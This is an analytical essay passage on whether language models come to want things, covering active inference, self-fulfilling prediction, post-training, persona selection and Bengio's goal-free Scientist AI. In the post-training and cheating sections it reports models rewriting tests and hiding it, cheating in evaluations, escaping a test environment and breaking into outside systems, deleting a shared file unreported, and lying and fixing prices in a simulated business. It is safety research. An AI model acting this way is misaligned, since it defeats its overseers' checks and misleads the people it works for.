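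The mathematics supports the objection. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) notes that any scheme that optimises some objective can be recast as minimising surprise, by writing the objective into the agent's preferences. So being able to describe an animal this way is no evidence that its goals came from prediction. The standard reply is that they came from natural selection, since animals that predicted their own starvation but did nothing to prevent it left fewer descendants.

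### One kind of state or two

A supporter could accept all this and still hold that the brain contains only predictions, some of which evolution has fixed. Yon and colleagues argue that a single state can't represent both that your hand is by your side and that you would like it to be on the mug. According to the theory, the brain handles this conflict by giving less weight to incoming sensations until the movement is complete. But people can monitor a hand while they reach, and correct the movement if something disturbs it. Desires and expectations also differ in addiction, where people may expect no pleasure from a drug and still feel driven to take it.

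People sometimes act to prevent what they predict. In Sun and Firestone's example, you predict that you will drink too much tonight, so you take less cash and ask your friends to keep an eye on you. If strong predictions fulfilled themselves, your prediction would make you drink more.

Klein argued in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018) that the proposed solutions are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. Klein later identified a further difficulty. The prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" has to resist contrary evidence, or a long thirst would teach you that you don't drink when thirsty. Yet it has to change at once if you learn that the water is contaminated. A theory that treats desires as separate from beliefs avoids this problem, because you can stop wanting the water without changing your other beliefs.

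*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) argues that the two sides are often discussing different theories. In the older theory, fixed optimistic predictions drive action. In the newer one, the agent scores plans against preferred outcomes, as in the hunger example, and standard computer models store those preferences separately from beliefs about the world. If such an agent prefers to see red but explores an entirely blue world, it learns to expect blue and still prefers red, so it has a belief and a desire in the ordinary sense. Wilson and colleagues, including Karl Friston, the theory's main architect, also write that active inference preserves the distinction between beliefs and desires.

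Other researchers have tried letting the agent learn its preferences from experience, by the same rule it uses for beliefs. Junker and colleagues illustrate the result with an agent that eats at the same restaurant every night. At first it orders at random and keeps a tally of what it eats. By chance it has spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, so it starts to favour spaghetti, which raises the tally further. Eventually it infers that it likes spaghetti and orders nothing else. In their simulations, agents that met obstacles more often than their goal learned to seek out obstacles.

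I find the case for separate desires convincing, at least for people. But the spaghetti-eater shows that a system can acquire something like a preference just by predicting itself and acting on the prediction, whereas the agent that prefers red had its goal before it started exploring.

### Language models and the missing loop

Kulveit and Hadshar's *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (2023) applies the theory to language models. They see little difference between a simulator, in janus's sense, and the predictive model that the theory places in the brain. They also argue that language models already act on the world, because people post their text online, carry out their plans and pick up their ways of explaining things. The models mainly lack a way to perceive the results. Developers train new models only occasionally, and on old text, so the feedback loop from a model's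 outputs to its inputs is slow and mostly broken.

The loop could tighten in several ways. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, list three, from loosest to tightest:

- A model's text ends up on the internet, and developers train the next model on it.
- Developers use conversations with a chatbot to train later versions of it.
- A model learns continuously from its own outputs and the users' replies.

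Kulveit and colleagues expect developers to tighten the loop for commercial reasons, since a tighter loop would help models adapt quickly to new information. They also expect it to make models better at recognising themselves. Someone watching dozens of security-camera feeds could find the one that shows them by waving a hand, and a model could similarly recognise itself by seeing the effects of its own words.

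The two accounts differ on whether such a model would want anything. In the post, Kulveit and Hadshar expect the model's beliefs to "pull" the world towards them, but write that this "doesn't mean GPT will 'want' anything". The later paper predicts a drive to modify the world that arises purely from minimising prediction error.

The post's main example supports only the weaker claim. A model writes a great explanation of a mathematical formula, people copy it into papers and blogs, and the next round of training strengthens whatever computation produced it. But training would have strengthened the same computation if a teacher had written the explanation. Suppose a model uses explanation A 60% of the time and explanation B 40%. If readers repost every B but only half of the As, and developers train each new model only on the reposts, the next three models use A 43%, 27% and 16% of the time.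 The readers' taste causes this shift towards B. It is the same kind of drift as in the forecaster that engineers kept retraining on the results of its own forecasts.

In the comments on *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, janus argued that an active inference system needs something like an optimism bias to pursue goals coherently, so that it predicts good futures and then acts to bring them about. Without one, janus expected a model in a closed loop to act to make the world more predictable, unlike animals. Kulveit agreed about the bias and guessed that in animals it begins with signals from inside the body, with evolution fixing predictions such as "not hungry" or "37°C" and later learning building on them. For example, a person might come to predict that she will wear a waterproof jacket when it rains, which is partly a belief and partly a preference.

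Another commenter thought that the loop was already closed, because a model reads its own earlier words as it writes. On this view, a model that has read "The cat sat on" wants to observe "the mat" and acts to bring that about. The commenter imagined a model writing a history of human tools while an outside process inserts unlikely words. The model would steer the text back towards a probable history. But if the process kept inserting words about bronze, the model would write about the Bronze Age. That looks more like belief than desire, because the model changes its text to fit the evidence, whereas a writer determined to discuss stone tools would return to them.

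### Models that predict themselves

In July 2026 a LessWrong writer argued that language models are best understood as predictors of themselves, with no reward or utility function underneath. On this account, an action is a belief that is more likely to come true because the predictor holds it, such as "I grab that glass of water". A goal is an outcome that the predictor expects and that depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" is not a goal because it doesn't depend on the predictor's actions, and "I will freeze" is not a goal because the predictor thinks it unlikely.

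In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised that a scenario was artificial and behaved unethically anyway. The writer suggests that it took the unethical option when it read the scenario as a puzzle or a simulation, and avoided it when it suspected a trap. A system with a stable preference about the outcome should behave more consistently, so the writer infers that Gemini works out which story it is in and continues it. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit a stable goal of doing whatever the testers seem to expect.

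The writer partly acknowledges a gap in the definition of a goal. Olympic athletes don't start out believing that they will win a medal, so the writer adds a lasting bias towards a belief, strong enough to make other beliefs and habits adapt to it. I think the glass of water needs such a bias too. "I grab the glass" and "I leave the glass" can both be self-fulfilling, like the fixed points of the share-price forecast, so either prediction would be accurate. Something other than accuracy has to decide between them, and we would ordinarily call that wanting a drink.

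### Creating a goal or revealing one

Closing the loop therefore lets a predictor affect what it will observe, but doesn't give it a goal distribution. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* reaches a similar conclusion about simple agents. Minimising free energy leads an agent only to fit its beliefs to its environment, unless it has preferences, in which case it also seeks out the observations it prefers.

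Three things could still happen when developers close the loop around a language model. The model may already have a bias that it could not act on before, like the agent that prefers red. It may pick up a bias from the loop, like the spaghetti-eater. Or the text may drift towards what readers like while the model continues to match the text's frequencies.

Researchers could tell these apart by putting several models in a simulated world of readers and comparing each with a frozen copy. If a frozen copy is given information about how reposting works and starts choosing its words so that explanation A spreads, even though readers prefer B, it had that goal before the loop closed. If only the retrained version does this, the loop created the goal.

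If no model does it, but all of them drift to B, the researchers could change the readers' taste to favour A. Models that only report frequencies would drift back to A as developers retrained them. A model that had acquired B as a goal would look for new ways to spread it, such as arguing that A is misleading.

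## A language model trained to complete tasks

A base model's predictions can't change the text it learns from. Developers then train the model further, first as an assistant that answers requests and then as an agent that can, for example, spend hours repairing software. During this *post-training*, the model's outputs begin to affect what it learns. If goals come from how people train a system, they should start to appear during this stage.

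### From text to tasks

Developers can get a crude assistant from a base model without further training. They write a few conversations in which an assistant gives helpful replies, add a new question and let the model continue the text. The examples make a helpful reply the most likely continuation, but the model is still only predicting text, as *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out.

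Post-training makes the assistant more reliable. The details vary between companies, but there are usually three kinds of training:

1. Example dialogues. Developers collect conversations with good replies and train the model to predict the replies, with the same loss as before.
2. Human preferences. The model writes several replies to one request, and people say which they prefer. Developers often train a second network to predict these choices by giving each reply a score. If replies A and B score r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so a lead of one point means about 73%. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more likely.
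3. Checkable results. The model gets a task whose outcome a program can check, such as software that has to pass a set of tests. It may reason at length, run commands and read what they return before it finishes. Training strengthens whatever it wrote in the runs that succeeded.

Developers also use these methods to give a model a particular personality. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes this as using the same algorithms with a more precise target, and notes that public research had barely explored it by mid-2026.

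Ordinary training on a fixed text x moves the parameters along ∇ ln P(x), which makes x more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a text y and receives a reward R, and training moves the parameters along R ∇ ln P(y). The example dialogues are fixed texts, so training on them doesn't select the model's outputs for their effects. Selection for effects begins with training on human preferences, which rewards a reply for its effect on a judge. A flattering reply and a correct one are reinforced equally if the judges like them equally. When the reward depends on checkable results, the effects extend to files and programs, and training can make a command more likely because of what it made possible fifty commands later.

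This selection doesn't require the model to look ahead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest repair makes a program pass its tests 10% of the time, and that rewriting the tests works 95% of the time. At first the model rewrites the tests in 1% of its runs. If developers keep only the runs that pass and train the model to repeat them, the share of runs that rewrite the tests grows to 9%, 48%, 90% and 99% over four rounds. If honest repairs worked 90% of the time, the share would reach only 1.2% after four rounds. The model might learn a narrow habit of rewriting tests or a general aim of making tests pass, and this training would reward both equally.

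Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025, sometimes returned the values that a test expected, or changed the test, instead of solving the problem. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Anthropic's own account of this behavior. Some users reported that the model also hid what it had done. The supplement argues that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective.

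### Long tasks and stubborn targets

Nate Soares gives a fuller argument for this in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). People had begun to say that language models didn't seem to want much, and to ask when those who had expected goal-seeking machines would change their minds. Soares answered that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that the two observations were the same.

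A long plan will run into obstacles that nobody foresaw. To complete the plan, a system has to notice each obstacle, find a way around it and return to its original target. If it changed targets at every obstacle, it would rarely finish anything. Returning to a target whatever gets in the way is what wanting means in the behavioural sense. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but we might say that one did if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

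Soares adds that a system may not pursue the target its developers trained it on. Its target could instead be a mix of things that correlated with success in training. People who later tried to shut the system down would be another obstacle to reaching that target.

There is some indirect evidence about the first claim. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* presents simple tests of qualities such as persistence and adaptability. In preliminary results, one test of adaptability had a correlation of 0.95 with agents' scores on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. So agents that are better at getting around obstacles also seem to be better at completing longer tasks. But researchers set the tasks in these tests, so the results don't show whether an agent has any target of its own.

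Paul Christiano made a similar objection in the comments on Soares's essay. If a system is good at saying which action would lead to the most X, and equally good at saying which would lead to the most Y, we can change what it "wants" by changing the prompt. Arguments that AI is dangerous depend on people being unable to do this. Christiano agreed that more powerful systems would be more likely to want things, but thought Soares had overstated the connection. He was more concerned that systems trained to earn high reward on many tasks would come to want reward.

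Other commenters thought the persistence might come from the program around the model. For example, a short program could prompt a model every hour for what a shop should do next to make a profit, and carry out the answer. The shop's strategy would adapt to every setback. But if somebody changed the prompt to ask how the shop could give away the most food, the same model would help with that instead. Soares's defenders replied that the combined system still wants something, which is all the essay claims. One commenter added that companies will keep giving such systems more freedom to deal with obstacles, so a dangerous system could emerge even if nobody trained a network with goals about the world.

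The commenters also tried to turn the dispute into a bet. One gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that judges liked at least as often as a random novel from a bookshop and, if that happened, an 85% chance that a system about as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. Others objected that the whole disagreement was about what "tool-like" meant, and nobody had said how to measure it. Blind readings could settle the first prediction, but they wouldn't show whether the system was tool-like.

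One commenter defined a tool as something with no unconditional preferences about the world outside its task. A calculator gives the same answer to a sum regardless of what depends on the answer. If someone builds the calculator into a program that trades shares for profit, the calculator is still a tool, but the program as a whole is not. This definition is close to Kenton and colleagues' test, and it can classify a model differently from the system that contains it.

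A later reviewer of Soares's essay found it correct but obvious, and said that nothing in it proves we are doomed. An AI might want to finish a task but want even more to act with integrity. Developers might shape its wants so that they don't lead it to turn on people in new situations. Or people might choose not to build machines that pursue long tasks by themselves.

Soares's argument also has little to do with prediction. It starts from tasks that somebody wants done in a world where plans run into obstacles, so even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show that a machine built only to predict would come to want things.

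### How much comes from imitation

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Steven Byrnes (2026) asks how an AI could do something impressive, like founding a successful company, when random actions would almost never achieve it. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI uses consequentialist reasoning, meaning it has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them, or it has learned to predict what a skilled person would do and does that.

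Byrnes thinks today's language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitating people, and that later training adds only a little consequentialist reasoning. Models that imitate ordinary people aren't ruthless by default, because most people aren't. But consequentialist reasoning, which searches for whatever actions best meet an objective, tends to turn "it is bad to lie" into "it is bad to get caught lying".

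Byrnes therefore sees two possible futures. In the one he expects, language models remain mostly imitators and never get far beyond what people already know, and some other kind of AI eventually overtakes them. In the other, developers find a way to give language models the full power of consequentialist reasoning, which also makes them ruthless.

Byrnes illustrates the supposed limit on imitation by imagining millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanity was once in a similar position, and invented writing, science and industry without outside help. The models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that if they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would accumulate. A method that worked for centuries would have to select ideas by their consequences, and the influence of the original human text would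 gradually fade.

Commenters objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so older studies that found it added little may soon be out of date. One also asked why a model couldn't imitate the process by which people invent things, including the social instincts that keep most inventors from being ruthless. Byrnes replied that models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but not how the person changes during that month, at least not well enough to apply that process to a subject missing from their training text.

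Even if Byrnes is right about where a model's abilities come from, that doesn't explain where its goals come from. Three lines of code were enough to turn a predictor into an agent, although nearly all the ability was in the predictor. Similarly, a small amount of later training could determine what a model's many imitated skills are used for.

Others doubt that the layer has to contain consequentialist reasoning. In another 2026 discussion on LessWrong, a commenter compared two programming agents. One searches for the actions that would maximise the chance that the software gets written, and may find that taking over the world is among them. The other has learned habits of thought that produce good code. It can follow the argument for taking over the world but isn't motivated by it, and starts thinking about the code. The commenter noted that people rely on both kinds of thinking. Reaching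 the Moon took a great deal of reasoning about consequences, while experts in established fields often just see the right thing to do.

The reply was that consequentialist reasoning is so powerful that somebody else could build a stronger agent by using more of it. That may be true, but it is a prediction about competition between developers, not evidence about how present models work. If a model can complete a long task using trained habits, it may satisfy Soares's definition of wanting during the task and still have no wish to protect or extend that goal afterwards.

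### The assistant as a character

If a base model can portray many characters, post-training might simply select one of them. Marks and colleagues set out this idea, the persona selection model, for Anthropic in February 2026. They call the selected character the Assistant and hold that post-training also refines it. People using a chatbot mostly interact with this character, so its beliefs and goals largely explain what the chatbot does.

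On this account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. This helps to explain a strange result called *emergent misalignment*, in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it began to express a desire to harm people. Suppose the model starts with the probabilities in the second column below. A competent assistant adds a security flaw without being asked 0.1% of the time, a careless one 5% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

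| Character | Before training | After insecure code nobody asked for | After insecure code the user asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and helpful | 94% | 11% | 94% |
| Careless | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| Malicious | 1% | 59% | 1% |

In the last column, all three characters are equally likely to write the code, so the example gives no evidence about which one is writing. Researchers did find that the broader bad behaviour disappeared when they changed the training prompts to ask for insecure code. But Marks and colleagues think it goes too far to treat all post-training as an update of this kind, because post-trained models have some internal features that their base models lack. In one study, these made up less than 1% of the features.

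In another example, Anthropic researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, which mentioned not revealing its secret goal. The model's continuation gave the goal as "making paperclips". Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but making them is a stock goal for dangerous AIs in the stories and essays that models learn from.

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the character accounts for all the agency in such a system. They describe a range of views:

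- On the *operating system* view, the trained network is still essentially a simulator in janus's sense, and any goals are the Assistant's.
- On the *shoggoth* view, named after a fictional monster, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and might one day stop.
- On the *router* view, post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses which character to portray. If developers reward long conversations, this mechanism might switch characters whenever a user gets bored, so the system would pursue attention although none of its characters wanted it.

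A router could even deceive people without any character lying. Suppose a model can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events up to 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to portray an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob, whose denial would be true, whenever the Olympics come up.

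The character may explain most of the behaviour, because post-training may mainly draw out abilities that the base model already has, and reusing a character is an easy way to fit training that consists almost entirely of conversations. But networks that started from random parameters, with no characters to reuse, have learned superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone. Training on results can therefore produce goal-directed behaviour without a character. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would make this kind of agency more likely to develop, though they hadn't noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when such training grew a great deal.

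Jack Lindsey, one of the three, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training (training a model to behave as its developers intend) often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If training selected one coherent character, we would expect a change in that character to affect the model's behaviour in nearly every context.

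Anthropic had reported in May 2026 that some training carries over to very different situations. Documents about the principles Claude should follow, stories about AIs behaving admirably, and conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical problems all helped. Demonstrations of the desired behaviour were often not enough. The persona account can explain part of this. An honest character would refuse to blackmail somebody in a test, but so would a character who suspected a test, so demonstrating the refusal does little to establish which of them the Assistant is. An explanation of why blackmail is wrong narrows the possibilities further. But a model might instead learn a rule that it applies only to scenes like those in its training, and then it would have no stable character. Lindsey's report makes it harder to assume that today's models have the same goals in every context.

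### A coin that lands the right way

To find out whether post-training creates preferences, we need to compare a post-trained model with its base model. Arghal and colleagues used only a post-trained model in their maze experiments. Marks and colleagues describe a simple comparison of this kind using Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the model must work out the probability of rolling a total of seven with two dice, a task Claude likes. If it lands tails, the model must write a program for poisoning a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

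The researchers repeated this with 50 versions, pairing each of five tasks that Claude prefers with each of five that it avoids, in both orders. The trained model consistently gave a higher probability to the result that led to the preferred task. The base model usually gave each result about 50%.

If the coin is fair, the trained model's forecast is bad. Of the probability it gave to "heads" and "tails", about 98.9% went to "heads". Its expected loss is therefore about 3.2 bits, compared with 1 bit for a forecast of 50%. Further training to predict such coin flips would remove this preference for heads, so it is unlikely to have come from the pursuit of accuracy.

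Swapping the two tasks is also a small version of the test for agency. "Heads" then leads to the disliked task, and the model favours "tails". The model seems to choose the word for its consequences, but Marks and colleagues point out that several explanations fit. The network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, it may have learned to expect stories that go the way the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may carry over to the other characters the network portrays, in this case the user.

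The preference may also be narrower than it looks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when given a plain list of instructions for making anthrax, with no conversation around it. A strong aversion to producing harmful text could explain both this and the avoidance of "tails". Comparing two harmless tasks, one liked and one disliked, would be a better test of general preferences.

The trained model also doesn't seem to carry one set of goals into everything it writes. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and, much as a base model would, completed the file instead of writing a poem. The same model did pursue a goal in a simulated business, where it colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations, but its instructions had told it to maximise profit.

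### How often models cheat

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported how often five models tried to break the rules when they had to find a hidden string of characters in simulated computer systems. The institute counted it as cheating if a model searched the internet for a solution, attacked a system outside the task or probed the testing software for the answer, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. The rates were 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit it when asked.

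In one run, a mistake in the setup made the task impossible. The model kept looking for a way to complete it, and eventually wrote and ran code that contacted services outside the institute's systems, setting off a security alert. This is close to what Soares described, since the model kept returning to its target despite the obstacles. The institute cautioned that cheating doesn't imply a human-like intention to deceive, and thought that cheating depended heavily on how developers train a model, not only on how capable the model is.

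Models differ much more in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a test that the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios use 11 environments, and the testers repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating included tampering with the scoring, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

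| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. All of these models are strong predictors of text, so strong prediction alone doesn't make a model cheat often. The table doesn't show what does, because the models differ in their base models, in how much they trained on tasks, in how easily they could exploit the programs that graded them, and in what their developers did to discourage cheating. Even the two Google models differ in several of these ways. To isolate the cause, researchers would have to give copies of one base model different kinds of post-training and then run the same scenarios on each.

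A cheating rate doesn't measure wanting either. An agent that overcomes every obstacle without cheating steers towards its target at least as reliably as one that cheats. A low rate could mean that a model gives up sooner, has a strong competing preference for following rules, or recognises that it is being tested. A high rate could partly reflect carelessness, which may explain the deleted file.

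More direct evidence indicates that training on results can cause trouble. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. It also describes how OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. After incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task as one of the underlying problems.

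### Prediction or results

Most of this evidence suggests that the wants researchers have observed come from post-training. The coin experiment is the clearest evidence, because the base model lacked the preference and the preference made the forecasts worse. But the experiment doesn't show which stage of post-training was responsible. A dislike of harmful tasks probably comes more from training on dialogues, human preferences and character than from training on results.

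Training on results is the more likely source of persistence and cheating. It is the stage that rewards a model for changing something outside the conversation, and it rewards a trick as much as honest work whenever the grader can't tell them apart. The incidents and the August study fit this explanation. But nobody has yet shown how persistent a base model would be if it had only imitated people who don't give up easily.

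Prediction still contributes a great deal, including a persistent agent's planning skills and some of its goals, like the paperclips. But according to the argument that a strong predictor would come to want something, it would want accurate predictions and whatever helps to get them. The models here pursued passing tests, hidden answers, profits and harmless tasks, and none of them pursued better predictions. A much stronger predictor might still develop such a want, but trained language models are poor evidence that it would.

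## Scientist AI: a proposal for a predictor without goals

If language models get most of their goals from training on conversations and tasks, developers could build a predictor and skip that training. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose something close to this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The lead author, Yoshua Bengio, won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning. Bengio and his colleagues don't think ordinary text prediction is safe enough, because a model that learns by imitating people may also imitate drives such as self-preservation, so they would also change what the model predicts.

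*Scientist AI* is named after an idealised scientist who explains the world without trying to change it. The system has two parts. The first generates theories that could explain the data. The second, the *inference machine*, takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X.

According to the proposal, the dangers it describes arise only when an AI combines intelligence, goals and a wide range of possible actions. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it could only report probabilities and would have no preference among outcomes, meaning that it would not favour one over another when all else is equal. A classifier trained on the logarithmic score has no such preference, but it would have one if its designers gave double weight to one of its categories.

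### Learning from its own theories

The first part weights each theory by its simplicity and its fit to the data:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true.

This resembles Solomonoff induction, except that the theories are statements about causes and effects in ordinary or formal language, which people can read. The machine averages the theories' predictions instead of using only the best theory. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but one is two bits shorter and so has four times the weight. Suppose also that a new chemical has a 1% chance of poisoning people under the shorter theory and a 60% chance under the longer one. The weighted average is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 60% = 12.8%, whereas a system that kept only the best theory would report 1%.

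Nobody can list every theory, so Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to generate theories in proportion to their weight, then use those theories to train the inference machine. A theory may give the probability that the grass is wet if it rains, for example, while a user asks for the probability that it rained if the grass is wet, which also depends on sprinklers, snow and other things. Engineers would use the theories to simulate many gardens, and the inference machine would learn from these to answer such questions quickly. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page but which a network can play well only after a huge number of simulated games.

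The group expects more computing power to make the system safer because the training objective has one best solution, the correct average over theories, and more computation brings the network closer to it. By contrast, an agent with more computing power may discover that tampering with its reward yields more reward than doing its task.

When a forecaster learns from past questions, several rules for handling the effects of its forecasts fit the same history. Scientist AI would also train on hypothetical questions. Two predictors that answered these differently could not both have a perfect score, so there would be a single best solution. But no real network reaches a perfect score. A network can miss a good theory if it never tries anything similar, and Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to mapping mountains with only an altimeter. They would also have the system reject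 questions that assume something impossible, because no answer to them is uniquely correct.

### Keeping goals out

The proposal includes several precautions against a hidden agent:

- Training uses a fixed set of data, and nothing that happens after the system answers a question can change its score.
- The system keeps no memory from one question to the next, so it has nowhere to store a long-term plan.
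- Users can ask what would happen if the system's answer had no influence on the world.
- A second copy can estimate whether releasing an answer would cause harm.

The group also considers whether some theories could contain scheming agents, as in the argument about Solomonoff induction. They reply that a hidden agenda makes a theory longer, and that ten extra bits cut its weight by a factor of 1,024. This doesn't fully answer the original argument, in which the schemers' theory could be shorter than the honest one.

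The second reply is better. The inference machine has a limited computing budget, so a theory that required it to simulate a schemer's plans would make its other predictions worse. But this protection weakens as the budget grows, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that more computing power makes the system safer. The proposal says this threat needs more research.

### LawZero's safety theorem

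Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop the idea. LawZero (2025) cited evidence that leading AI models were developing deceptive and self-preserving behaviour. It started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). Goldman reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (January 2026) that new research had improved Bengio's outlook "by a big margin".

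The most detailed result comes from *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which starts with the training data. A base model trained on a Flat Earth Society page learns to continue such pages. The proposed predictor would instead receive a record that the society made a certain claim in 2025, and would have to estimate separately whether the claim is true. Only measurements, computed results and proofs would enter the data as facts. Users could then ask whether a claim is true and get a different answer than if they asked what people would say. The predictor would be trained from scratch rather than built on a language model that had already learned to imitate people.

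The proposal also requires *consequence-invariant* training, in which no part of the process may reward or select a predictor for the effects of its answers. This rules out both reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and keeping whichever version performed best after release. Developers may add later observations to the data for a new predictor, which partly reopens the retraining loop. But if the data also include what the old predictor announced, the new one could in principle separate the announcement's effect from other causes.

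The formal definition relies on symmetry. Suppose a marker moves left or right along a line, and forecasting a step to the right makes that step more likely. A forecaster that treats left and right symmetrically can't draw the marker towards +5 from both sides, because it would then have to draw the marker towards −5 as well. It could still draw the marker towards 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 in place. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They prove that the ideal predictor has the required symmetry, and they ask that the training process have it too.

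The theorem concerns predictors that are still imperfect. People specify a harm, such as an AI escaping human control, and a *guardrail* withholds any answer that the predictor expects to make this harm too much more likely. A predictor is *dangerous* if its answers would still raise the risk by more than an agreed amount. Then, at every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

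Suppose randomly initialised networks are sorted into groups with similar losses. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply the share within a group. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. The proof is short because the share in every group after training is at most C × R, so the overall share is too.

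The argument therefore depends on C and R being small, and nobody can calculate either in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users to cause serious harm. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

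Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the mistakes may not be independent. If one predictor in a million underestimated the harm of flattery in general, that single error could produce all 10,000 approvals, and R would be at least 10⁻⁶. They also warn in their appendix that dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful errors hardly affect the loss.

If Langosco is right about what training favours, dangerous predictors could be much more common among trained networks than among equally accurate random ones, and C could be large. If gradient descent removes any tendency to scheme, as the commenter who answered him thought, C could be small. The theorem assumes a limit on C, so it doesn't settle their disagreement, but it identifies a quantity they disagree about. Researchers could train many small predictors and look for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding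 many would refute a claim that dangerous predictors are rare, though finding none would not prove it.

LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It covers goals that arise inside the predictor, but not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or several predictors interacting. It also doesn't rule out knowledge that the network uses but can't express in words. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that the system may fail to report knowledge but won't give deceptive answers. The 2026 paper gives requirements for labelling the data but no complete algorithm, and leaves experiments to future work. Some critics also think that Scientist AI will arrive too late, because leading models are improving so fast and cost so much to match.

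### An oracle with no concept of itself

Byrnes had earlier proposed a *non-consequentialist oracle*, which searches its world model for a fixed number of steps and gives its best guess without modelling the effects of that guess. It couldn't deliberately deceive, because that requires predicting the effects of one's words.

Byrnes's fuller design, in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), is a predictor whose world model contains no concept of itself. If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from the news that somebody was running an AI project there, but it would not conclude that it was that project. To look for a cancer cure, users would ask for the most likely scenario in which somebody discovers one within ten years. The answer might describe a scientist combining two therapies, which the users could then try.

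The answer could also describe a plague that ends cancer by killing everyone. Byrnes suggests asking for the next scenario, checking that its probability isn't extremely small, and asking what else the treatment would do. Once the oracle is famous, it might respond to a question about Alzheimer's disease by predicting that scientists in Mexico will get the cure from their oracle, and then have to predict that oracle's answer. Users could avoid this by asking about a discovery made by people with no access to oracles.

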